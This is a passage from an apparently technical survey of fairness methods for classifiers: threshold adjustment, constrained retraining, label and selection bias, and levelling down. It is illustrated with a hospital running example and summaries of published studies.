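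## What does adjusting the decision threshold change?

The quickest way to close a gap is to change the cut-off without changing the model. The hospital in the running example needs only the score, group and recorded label of each past patient to choose new cut-offs, and only a new patient's score and group to apply them. It does not have to know why the gap arose, so it can easily adjust the cut-offs in cases where doing so does no good.

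### How group-specific thresholds work

The hospital can reach demographic parity by lowering the cut-off in the group with the lower selection rate, or raising it in the other group, until the two rates match. It can reach equal opportunity by matching the true positive rates in the same way. Lowering a cut-off never reduces a group's true positive rate, so if the scores are fine-grained enough, the hospital can reach any target rate in both groups. Hardt and colleagues search for the target with the lowest expected loss from mistakes.

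If the number of places is fixed, only one target rate will fill them. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, fill exactly $k$ places with equal true positive rates as follows:

1. Rank the past patients in each group by score, and note beside each one the share of the group's recorded cases found so far.
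2. Merge the groups into one list, ordered by that share.
3. Take the first $k$ people and count how many come from each group.
4. Use these counts as quotas for new patients, and fill each quota from the top of the group's ranking.

Equalized odds is harder to reach, because the false positive rates have to match as well. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and the pairs for all possible cut-offs form the group's ROC curve. Plain cut-offs can equalize both rates only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at their ends, where the hospital selects everybody or nobody.

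Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs. Suppose a strict cut-off in group A selects 50% of the people who need care and 5% of those who don't, while a lenient one selects 90% and 25%. If the hospital applies each cut-off to a random half of the group, it selects 70% and 15%. If a single cut-off in group B also selects 70% and 15%, the groups have equalized odds. In group A, patients above both cut-offs always get a place, patients below both never do, and those in between have a 50% chance.

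Mixing two cut-offs in this way can lower the model's accuracy for one group to match a group it predicts less well, but it can't make the scores more informative. The group the model predicts worst therefore limits the best pair of rates that all groups can share.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't change the labels, the scores or the order of people within a group. If one patient in group B scores higher than another, no plain cut-off can select the lower-scoring patient without also selecting the higher-scoring one.

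### The running example

In version 1, random under-recording gave all 200 needy people in group B a score of 0.4, while the healthy people in the group scored 0. If the hospital lowers B's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2, it selects all 200 and nobody else. This fully corrects the selection in group B, even though 120 labels are still wrong.

In version 2, 80 of the 200 people in group B who need care score 1. The other 120 have never seen a doctor and score 0, like the 800 healthy people. To match group A's selection rate of 20%, the hospital has to select 120 more people from group B, but the remaining 920 all have the same score. It has to pick at random, and on average $120 \times 120/920 \approx 16$ of the 120 extra people will need care.

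| Group B | Version 1, before | Version 1, after | Version 2, before | Version 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 0 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Needy people selected | 0 | 200 | 80 | about 96 |
| Healthy people selected | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 104 |
| Gap in selection rates with group A | 20 points | 0 | 12 points | 0 |
| True positive rate, by true need | 0% | 100% | 40% | about 48% |

The selection gap is zero after both adjustments, but in version 2 about 104 people who need care still don't get it. The hospital would have to select everyone in group B to reach all of them by moving the cut-off.

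The effect also depends on the fairness measure. In version 2, the recorded true positive rate is already 100% in both groups, so a hospital that aimed for equal opportunity would change nothing. In version 1, equal opportunity leads to the right cut-off, but equalized odds also requires the groups' false positive rates to match. By the recorded labels, 120 of the people newly selected in group B do not need care, so the group's false positive rate appears to rise to 120/920, or 13%. Judged by those labels, the most accurate way to match that rate in group A is to give places at random to about 104 of its 800 healthy people.

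*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) examines this dependence on labels more generally. Cut-offs chosen for demographic parity on mislabelled data still give equal selection rates on the true data, because selection rates do not depend on labels. Wrong labels do shift the cut-offs chosen for equal opportunity. Demographic parity is therefore more robust to label bias, although version 2 shows that equal selection rates may achieve little.

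### Shifted scores and misordered people

A threshold can repair a bias that shifts a group's scores, but it cannot repair one that puts people within the group in the wrong order. Some algebra shows why version 1 is repairable. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance that a member of group B with inputs $x$ needs care, and suppose the hospital fails to record a share $\rho$ of the group's cases at random. The chance that such a person is recorded as needing care is then

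$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = (1-\rho)\,\eta(x).$$

Whoever has the higher $\eta$ also has the higher $\tilde{\eta}$, so the order does not change. In version 1, $\rho$ is 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the true scale corresponds to $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ on the recorded one. When label errors depend only on the true class, the best classifier for the faulty labels differs from the best one for the correct labels only in its threshold, a general result that *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes as well known. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that many kinds of error that depend on the individual also preserve the order.

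Adjusting the threshold does not work in version 2, because 120 needy people score no higher than the healthy ones. Correcting the 120 labels would not be enough either. The model would still have identical inputs for all 920 people without records, so it would give each a score of 120/920, or 0.13.

Misordering can be less extreme than this. Suppose healthy city residents score 0.45 because they visit clinics often, and rural residents who need care score 0.4 because they rarely do. A threshold low enough to select the rural residents would also select the healthy city residents.

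*Reranking individuals* (2024) argues that when there is no bias within groups to correct, a bias mitigation method can at best match threshold adjustment. A developer who retrains a model for fairness should therefore be able to say which people within a group the original model ranked in the wrong order. If there are none, adjusting the thresholds would do at least as well.

### The case for thresholds

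The strongest theoretical argument for the method is a theorem by Hardt and colleagues. Let $R^*$ be the best possible score, the actual probability of the outcome given a person's inputs and group. Any fair rule that uses all the inputs has an equally good counterpart that uses only $R^*$ and the group, because people in the same group with the same $R^*$ are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their other inputs. The counterpart replaces each person's inputs with those of a randomly drawn person who has the same score and group, then applies the original rule. This leaves each group's error rates and the average loss from mistakes unchanged.

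Real models only approximate $R^*$. Let $\hat{R}$ be a model's score, $\hat{Y}$ the best equalized-odds rule that uses only $\hat{R}$ and the group, and $Y^*$ the best equalized-odds rule of any kind. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat{Y},Y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*,Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat{R},R^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of a decision, at most 1. The distance $d_K$ compares the shares of people who score above a cut-off under $\hat{R}$ and under $R^*$, and takes the largest difference over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes. If the shares never differ by more than one percentage point, adjusting thresholds costs at most 0.028 more than the best fair rule. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

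*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) collects related results for other fairness measures. One cut-off per group is optimal for demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If selected people must have the same chance of the outcome in every group, the best rule sometimes selects people in a group who score below a cut-off instead of above it, which excludes that group's highest scorers.

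Even an optimal fair rule may be expensive. Hardt and colleagues calculated the cost to a lender using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that lending at a given score was profitable if at least 82% of borrowers with that score did not default. The table shows the lender's profit as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every racial group | 99.3% |
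| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender so much because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups, and the lender had to treat white applicants as if their scores were equally uninformative. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a lender that bears the cost of poor predictions has a reason to improve them. They recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option. The calculation also leaves out the legal ban on American lenders using race in credit decisions, which Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) note in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*.

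The theorem does not guarantee that the cause of the bias is gone, because $Y$ is whatever outcome is recorded in the data. By the theorem's standard, even the hospital's original rule in version 2 cannot be improved, although it misses 120 people.

### Comparing thresholds with other methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether threshold adjustment is inferior to fairness methods that change the data or the training, as many researchers had assumed because it is so simple. They used 11,000 models in 11 evaluation tasks on six datasets. They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. The methods compared often started from different underlying models, so one could look better because its model was more accurate. Threshold adjustment also usually had to meet equalized odds exactly, while the other methods only came close and so lost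 less accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing to remove the first flaw. They take a model trained for fairness, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the group thresholds that make its decisions as accurate as possible. This shows how good the underlying scores are and allows an equal comparison with a model trained without any constraint. To remove the second flaw, they worked out how to choose thresholds when the true and false positive rates may differ between groups by up to a chosen amount $r$. Allowing a small difference can also make coin flips unnecessary.

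For each of five census datasets, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all of them, picked the most accurate one without regard to fairness, and adjusted its thresholds for every level of $r$ in steps of 0.01. On data held back for testing, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result was the same on another dataset, which covered medical spending.

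On three of the five census datasets, however, the most accurate scores came from a model that used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing better scores, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. But one training method took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Two studies support this picture. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) used census data on income to examine an algorithm that balances accuracy and fairness during training. The resulting decision rule imitated group-specific thresholds, although the algorithm had no access to people's group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained a model with a fairness method until the gap fell below a set level, then adjusted its outputs. This combination usually performed somewhere between the two methods used alone. According to the paper, adjusting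 outputs also does not correct any bias in the model's internal representation of the data.

### When the scores have lost information

Adjusting thresholds can fail badly if the model has discarded information that a fair rule would need. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, a group $A$ and one other input $X$, all coded 0 or 1. $Y$ is 1 for half of the people. $A$ equals $Y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $X$ equals $Y$ with probability $1-2\varepsilon$.

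Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05, so that $A$ is right 95% of the time and $X$ 90% of the time. The yes-or-no model with the fewest errors uses only $A$, so it selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. An adjustment based on that output cannot distinguish people within a group, so it can equalize the odds only by treating everyone alike, which is no better than chance. But deciding by $X$ alone would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of only 10%.

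The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities. By Bayes' rule, members of group 1 score 0.99 if $X=1$ and 0.68 if $X=0$, while members of group 0 score 0.32 and 0.01 respectively. Cut-offs of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 select exactly the people with $X=1$. They use information in the data that the yes-or-no output discarded.

Probabilities do not always help. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues limit how many inputs a linear model may use, or how much weight it may put on them. The model again relies on $A$ and drops $X$, so everyone in a group gets the same score. The remedy is to take fairness into account during training. Their procedure does this and then also adjusts the output, because a model that satisfies equalized odds on its training data will rarely satisfy it exactly on new people.

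Cruz and Hardt found no sign of these failures in their data, perhaps because the best algorithms for tables of census data come close to the best possible score. They did not test images or text, where this is less certain. They also measured accuracy and fairness against the recorded answers, so their results do not show how thresholds perform when the labels are biased.

### Four public programmes

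Benchmark datasets leave out much of what happens when an agency chooses whom to help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied four such choices, three of them in projects with government agencies. Each programme could help only a limited number of people, properties or projects, so the researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected that had the recorded outcome. They measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' true positive rates.

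| Setting | Number selected | Recorded outcome | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | Jail booking within a year | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 500 | Serious safety violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| Support for students, El Salvador | 10,000 | Dropping out of school | Students old for their grade and others | 0.71 |
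| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | Project not fully funded | Schools with more and less poverty | 0.83 |

Before any adjustment, true positive rates differed substantially between groups in every setting. In Kansas, the rate was about 50% higher for white people, and in El Salvador the difference between groups reached 250%. The team chose quotas on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do. The gaps shrank greatly, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. The small size of these changes matters because high p-values alone would not rule out a loss of precision, which a small study could miss.

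Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity explains the result. When there are few places, the people just above and just below the cut-off are all at high risk, so swapping some of them barely affects precision. They expected precision to fall more in programmes with more places, where the agency has to go further down the list. But when they varied the number of places in the Kansas data, the adjustment barely changed precision at any size they tried. Results were less stable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort.

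In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, the same group (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) then compared thresholds with other fixes in the same four settings. Only methods with group-specific cut-offs removed the gaps consistently. Deleting the protected attribute and resampling the training data helped in some settings but not in others. Choosing a fairer model from those already trained could greatly reduce precision, which fell by nearly half in the crowdfunding data. A fairness constraint during training also did poorly, but the comparison put it at some disadvantage because the constraint applied to the model's original cut-off, which the team then had to move to select the right number of people.

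The team also chose a separate model for each group and combined the models using group-specific thresholds, which worked well. In a preliminary test with one threshold for everyone, the separate models no longer improved either fairness or accuracy, so most of the improvement probably came from the group-specific thresholds.

Both studies use recorded outcomes, and Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that these can be biased. In Kansas, for example, a jail booking depends on policing as well as a person's mental health.

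Label bias can also make a fix look worse than it is. Suppose the hospital in version 1 has only 200 places and gives 100 to each group instead of all 200 to group A. Everyone selected still needs care, but according to the recorded labels, only about 40 of the 100 people from group B do. Measured precision therefore falls from 100% to 70%, and an auditor would wrongly report that the fairer allocation made selection much less precise.

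In version 2, equalizing selection rates means that fewer needy people get support. Suppose the hospital has 280 places, enough for the 200 people in group A and the 80 in group B who score 1. If it equalizes selection rates at 14%, it takes 60 places from needy people in group A and gives them to people chosen at random in group B, of whom only about eight need care. The number of needy people who get support falls from 280 to about 228.

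### Small groups and small gaps

Threshold adjustment can fail to close the gap it targets when the model is applied to new data. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a widely used open-source tool for setting group thresholds to models in eight evaluations, including loans, criminal justice and health care. When selection rates had differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points, aiming for demographic parity reduced the difference in 9 of 14 cases. Those 14 cases are not fully independent, because five used the same law-school data. When the rates had differed by less than 5 points, the adjustment increased the difference in three of four cases.

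Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The test data for COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the adjustment reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. Woodworth and colleagues show why exact equality is unrealistic in small groups. If one group has two people with the outcome and another has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates can match only if the model identifies everyone with the outcome or none of them.

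The remaining failure had a different cause. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same data that trained the model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, can fit their training data almost perfectly, so their scores on that data do little to predict how they will score new people. When a random forest predicted students' results, the adjustment increased its gap from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007.

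The accuracy results were also less reassuring than those from the four public programmes. In one of the law-school evaluations, all three models closed about 96% of the gap, but two lost around 15 percentage points of accuracy and the third lost only one. Part of the loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the tool also switched to a different accuracy measure when it chose the thresholds.

The loan data show that a closed gap can be misleading. A model that predicted default flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The adjustment made the rates nearly equal by flagging about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. As a result, the model wrote off far more of the poorer borrowers as likely defaulters than it had before the adjustment.

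## When does retraining remove a bias, and when does it relearn it?

Adjusting a threshold leaves the model's scores unchanged. Retraining can change them, but the word covers several fixes. A hospital can refit its model on the same data, refit it without the field that records group membership, or refit it under a fairness constraint, which limits a chosen gap between groups during training. Retraining on corrected data or a new target differs from these because the hospital first changes the labels or the outcome the model predicts.

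### Fitting the same data again

A model retrained on the same records learns the same pattern. In version 1 of the running example, still only 80 of the 200 needy people in group B have a record of need, so all 200 score 0.4 again and the hospital still selects none of them. Newer records would not help if the hospital kept recording need the same way.

Retraining helps when the bias came from how the model was trained. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained image classifiers on seven datasets with many different settings. The optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), its learning rate and the choice of pretrained starting weights affected accuracy and the gaps between groups more than network depth and batch size did. A carefully tuned ordinary model often did as well as models trained with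 fairness methods. But tuning only improves how well a model predicts the recorded labels, so it cannot correct labels that are wrong.

### Leaving out the group

Leaving out the group field repairs version 1 but not version 2. In version 1, needy people in both groups then score 0.7, because group A's accurate records outweigh group B's faulty ones. If group B were $k$ times as large as group A, this score would be $(200+80k)/(200+200k)$. At $k=5$ it would fall to 0.5, and the hospital would select nobody.

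According to Favier and colleagues, this fix is suitable only if people with the same inputs have the same true chance of the outcome in both groups. If random label errors then distort the data, the recorded chances in one group are a linear function of those in the other. In their toy dataset, the share of men with a positive label is 0 for bachelor's degrees, 3/4 for master's degrees and 1 for doctorates. The shares for women are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, exactly two-thirds of the men's, which fits a process that lost a third of the women's positive labels. To look for this pattern in a real model, an analyst can switch the group field in each record and check whether the new scores are close to a linear function of the old ones.

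A close enough proxy for the group can undo the fix even where the fix is suitable. In version 1, such a proxy would return the score to 0.4.

### How a constraint enters training

The simplest constraint is a penalty added to the quantity that training minimises. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, study this one for demographic parity:

$$\text{loss}(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{group }1} \sigma(f(x_i)) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{group }0} \sigma(f(x_i)) \right)^2$$

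The function $\sigma$ maps each score $f(x_i)$ into the range from 0 to 1, so the bracket approximates the difference in selection rates. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes that difference more heavily, but if $\lambda$ is too large, the model may give nearly everyone the same answer.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constraint into costs for individual records instead. Their method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. For equal opportunity, the problem is to find the model $h$ with the fewest errors such that

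$$\left|\text{TPR}_a(h) - \text{TPR}(h)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for each group } a,$$

where TPR without a subscript is the true positive rate for everyone together. Each group may differ from the overall rate by $\varepsilon$, so two groups may differ from each other by up to twice that, as Defrance and colleagues point out for one published version of the method. With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, each group gets a multiplier $\lambda_a$, positive or negative, and the objective becomes

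$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{err}(h) + \sum_a \lambda_a \left[\text{TPR}_a(h) - \text{TPR}(h)\right].$$

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses a model to make $L$ small, and the other chooses multipliers, up to a fixed total size, to make $L$ large. The second player can use any gap to increase $L$, so the first does best by closing it.

For fixed multipliers, $L$ splits into a cost for each record. Rejecting a person with a positive label costs 1, and selecting that person costs

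$$\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \frac{\sum_b \lambda_b}{p},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of all records that belong to group $a$ and have a positive label, and $p$ is the share with a positive label in any group. For a negative label, selecting costs 1 and rejecting costs nothing. Training then runs as follows:

1. Start with multipliers of zero.
2. Calculate both costs for each record. The cheaper decision becomes its label for this round, and the difference between the costs becomes its weight.
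3. Train a model on the weighted records.
4. Measure the gap and shift the multipliers so that it costs more.
5. Repeat until neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount.

The result is a mixture of the models from all rounds, and each decision uses one of them at random. With only two groups, a developer can instead try a grid of multipliers and keep the best single model.

In Version 1, suppose the multipliers raise the weight of a recorded case in group B from 1 to 2. Because group A has 200 recorded cases and group B only 80, the formula lowers the weight of a recorded case in group A by 0.4, to 0.6. Every other record still has a weight of 1. Among the 200 look-alikes in group B, the 80 recorded cases now have a total weight of 160, against 120 for the unrecorded ones, so the model selects all 200. In group A, the 200 needy people have a total weight of 120 and there are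 no unrecorded cases among them, so the model selects them too. Both true positive rates are 100%, and the constraint has corrected the decisions without any information about which labels were wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It removed most of the gaps with little loss of accuracy, though the relative loss was largest for the Dutch occupation data. Judged by the recorded labels, it matched or beat threshold adjustment, relabelling and reweighting. Cruz and Hardt later found that it was one of the two best training methods they tried, but no better than group thresholds.

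Constrained training has a practical advantage over group thresholds, because it needs to know people's group only during training. Deep networks, however, may work out the group for themselves. Lohaus and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for 72 pairs of a target (such as smiling) and a protected attribute (such as being young). In 71 of the 72 cases, strengthening the fairness penalty made it easier for a simple classifier to read the protected attribute from the network's last layer. For one pair, the classifier's accuracy in identifying a person's sex reached 98%.

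On some tasks, Lohaus and colleagues could also closely imitate the penalised networks' decisions by adjusting an ordinary network's score up or down according to the predicted group. On those tasks, the constraint did little more than set a hidden threshold for each group. They conclude that such models are probably unlawful in many American settings, because a 1991 law bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

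### Recovering the right model from biased labels

A fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate on its training data, but if those data are wrong, it may make the model more accurate on the true outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove that a model trained on biased data under an equal opportunity constraint can be the best possible model for the true outcomes.

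Their theorem assumes that group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. The best classifier $h^*$ selects the same fraction of each group, and each person's true outcome disagrees with it with probability $\delta$, independently of everything else. The two groups therefore have equal base rates. Group A's data are accurate. In group B, each true positive stays in the data with probability $\beta_1$ and each true negative with probability $\beta_0$. A share $\rho$ of the remaining positives then gets a negative label, again at random. The model must be able to treat the groups differently. If

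$$(1-r)(1-2\delta) + r\left[(1-\delta)(1-2\rho)\beta_1 - \delta\beta_0\right] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\delta) + r\left[(1-\delta)\beta_0 - \delta(1-2\rho)\beta_1\right] > 0,$$

then, with unlimited data, $h^*$ has the fewest recorded errors of all the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that $h^*$ passes the fairness test on the biased data. The errors and deletions affect group B's positives at random, so the remaining positives are a random sample, and $h^*$ selects the same share of them as before.

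Second, no other permitted classifier may make fewer recorded errors than the correct model. In version 1, a model that rejects everyone in group B makes 80 recorded errors there, while the correct model makes 120, so ordinary training would reject them all. Equal opportunity would then force the model to reject all 200 needy people in group A as well. This would remove 40 errors in group B but add 200 in group A, so the correct model has fewer errors overall. The first inequality generalizes this comparison, and the second covers a model that selects everyone. For version 1, their left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1.

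The conditions are easy to meet when group B is small. If the group makes up a quarter of the population or less, the conditions hold for any $\delta$ below one-third, however many of the group's positives are missing or mislabelled.

Equalized odds fails under label bias. As with thresholds, the correct model for version 1 has a recorded false positive rate of 13% in group B and 0% in group A, so the constraint rules it out. If the only fault is that group B's positives are missing at random, the constraint works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

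Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Blum and Stangl give an example in which half of each group is truly positive, but half of group B's positives are missing from the data. The correct model then selects one-third of group B's remaining records and half of group A's, which violates parity. Their claim that parity has similar limitations under label bias is too pessimistic. Sharma and Deshpande's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2024) derives conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier. When the only fault is mislabelled positives, the main condition simplifies to $1 - 2\delta - 2r\rho(1-\delta) > 0$, the same as for equal opportunity. Version 1 meets this condition, and selecting 20% of each group is correct there. Sharma and Deshpande's result is harder to accept when people are missing from the data, because Blum and Stangl's counterexample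 also satisfies its conditions.

Recovery is possible for the same reason that a threshold can repair version 1, which is that the bias leaves people within the group in the same order. Sharma and Deshpande show that this remains true when people are also missing from the data. If $\eta(x)$ is the true chance of the outcome for someone in group B, the chance in the biased data is

$$\tilde\eta(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\eta(x)}{(1-c)\,\eta(x) + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}.$$

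This rises whenever $\eta$ does, so wherever the theorem applies, adjusting the thresholds could have done the same job.

Their other results show that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and also relax the assumptions. The noise may vary between people as long as it stays below a limit. For arbitrary data, they compare the constrained model with one that may decline to judge uncertain cases. Under the same inequalities, the two models agree on everyone the second one judges. Another version covers any type of model, provided that small distortions of the data would not change which model is best, but it tolerates much less bias. If distortions of up to 5% would leave the best model unchanged, half the population is in group B and nobody is missing, it allows for losing up to 10% of group B's positive labels, compared with 60% in version 1.

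Compounding bias can also prevent retraining from recovering the right model. Suppose group B in version 1 were twice as large, with 400 needy people, and the hospital lost 60% of their recorded cases in each of two rounds. After the first round, 160 cases remain, and the equal opportunity constraint still recovers the right model. After the second, only 64 remain. Selecting all the needy people now produces 336 recorded errors, while selecting nobody produces 264, so the constrained model selects nobody in either group. Sharma and Deshpande derive general limits of this kind but caution that their models of bias are too simple to represent the real history of bias.

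Even a successful constraint leaves the labels as they were. If the hospital's next team refits version 1 without it, the bias returns.

### When the constraint does not fit the bias

Version 2 breaks the theorem's assumption that the missing labels are random, because the 120 unrecorded people have different inputs from the 80 recorded ones. Equal opportunity already holds on the recorded labels, so the constraint has no effect.

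Favier and colleagues offer a way to notice the difference. Suppose that the groups truly have the same base rate $p$ and that random label errors explain the recorded gap. Then, with $\tilde{Y}$ as the recorded label, $p$ must satisfy

$$1 - \frac{P(\tilde{Y}=0 \mid a)}{\max_x P(\tilde{Y}=0 \mid x,a)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid a)}{\max_x P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid x,a)}$$

in both groups. In version 1, group A allows only 20% and group B allows anything from 8% to 20%, so the sole possibility is 20%, which is correct. In version 2, group A allows only 20% and group B only 8%. No base rate fits both, so random label errors in equally needy groups cannot have produced these data. The check does not identify the real fault, and it needs precise estimates of the highest chances in each group, which real data seldom provide.

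Their main warning concerns selection bias. A model's selection rates depend on who is in the data, though not on the labels. Suppose the hospital labels everyone correctly, but half of group B's needy people are missing from its data, leaving 100 needy and 800 healthy people. An ordinary model would identify need perfectly, selecting 11% of group B's records and 20% of group A's. A demographic parity constraint would require the model to close that gap, and the way to do so with the fewest errors is to select 80 of the 800 healthy people as well. This would create a gap in the other direction in the real population, where the hospital would select all 200 needy people in group B plus 80 healthy ones, or 28% of the group, against 20% of group A.

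This explains the results of an earlier simulation that Favier and colleagues re-examine. Models with a parity penalty handled label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. One model avoided the problem because its developers calculated the penalty on a separate, unbiased sample of people. That sample needed no labels, so this approach may be realistic where an agency can survey the population but cannot observe everyone's outcome.

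The table shows how many of group B's 200 needy people the hospital selects after each kind of retraining.

| Retraining | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, no constraint | 0 | 80 |
| Without the group field | 200 | 80 |
| Equal opportunity | 200 | 80 |
| Equalized odds | 200, plus about 104 healthy people in group A | 80 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 80 to about 96 |

In version 2, any common selection rate in the last cell's range, 8% to 20%, produces exactly 120 recorded errors. Training therefore doesn't favor selecting more people in group B over selecting fewer in group A. A rate of 8% closes the gap, but nobody in group B is better off and 120 needy people in group A lose their support.

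### Levelling down in image models

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers trained on CelebA with existing fairness methods, including penalties, oversampling and adversarial training, to the same models trained without them. The methods narrowed the gaps in error rates between men and women, but they lowered accuracy for both groups, not just the better-off one. All but one also lowered true positive rates, which equal opportunity requires to be the same across groups.

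Their explanation builds on the split of error into noise, bias and variance. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its true positive rate there is close to 100% in every group and a fairness constraint on the training data has nothing to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new images and comes mostly from a difference in variance. Anything that makes the model worse for everyone, such as adding noise to its training, can still shrink that gap, since a model that guesses at random has equal error rates across groups. Simpler models make many errors on their training data, so a constraint can have an effect there. The argument assumes the image labels are correct, and it does not apply to demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

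If variance is the problem, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending existing ones that shared a label. With 10,000 real training images, accuracy for the worse-off sex rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 to 25 points. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement. The results were stronger when they divided people by both sex and true label and generated images for whichever group was doing worst. With 160,000 images, the worst group's accuracy rose from 62% to 68% and the gap between the sexes fell from 22 to 12 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) also reports that adding generated data avoided levelling down on all its datasets, including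 CelebA.

Tan and colleagues tested the finding more widely, tuning every method separately on each of seven datasets. A penalty on the gap made both groups worse off on five of the seven test sets. On HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset, it narrowed the AUC gap between younger and older patients from 0.041 to 0.031, but AUC for the worse-off group fell from 0.847 to 0.826. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique with no fairness goal, improved both groups on all seven datasets, the best result by their test. They also describe this as a gain in parity, but in their averages the accuracy or AUC gap grew on five datasets, sometimes only slightly.

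The same thing can happen outside image recognition. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system scored better on the settlement's compliance measure, but the measure did not prevent it from raising advertisers' costs, which meant fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

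*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to measures that only compare groups, and proposes that developers focus on harms instead. The review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) advises reporting each group's performance as well as the gap between groups. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets users require a minimum true positive rate in every group, for example 70% in a skin-disease classifier, so that a model cannot meet the requirement by getting worse for the better-off group. In version 2 of the running example, though, even a minimum of 100% would change nothing, because the hospital would calculate the rate from the recorded cases.

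## What does correcting the training data repair?

Data correction changes the training records, or how much each one counts, before training begins, whereas a fairness constraint leaves the records unchanged and limits what the model may do with them. Reweighting makes some records count for more than others, and resampling has nearly the same effect by copying some records and dropping others. Relabelling changes the recorded answers. A hospital can also add people to the data by collecting more cases, or add an input by measuring something new about everyone.

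Reweighting and resampling use only data the hospital has already recorded. Relabelling does too if a formula picks which labels to change, but it adds new evidence if a nurse re-examines the patients.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three situations that call for correction. An employment bureau's records may show whom companies hired when they favoured white men for senior jobs. Interviewers in a hospital survey may interpret a vague question such as "Is the patient anxious?" differently, so that one region seems to have more anxious patients. And a bank may find that ethnicity helps predict repayment because it is correlated with whether a borrower's family could help after a job loss, which the bank can't easily observe. In the bank's case the labels are correct and an input is missing, but Kamiran and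 Calders propose the same methods for all three.

### Weights from group and label

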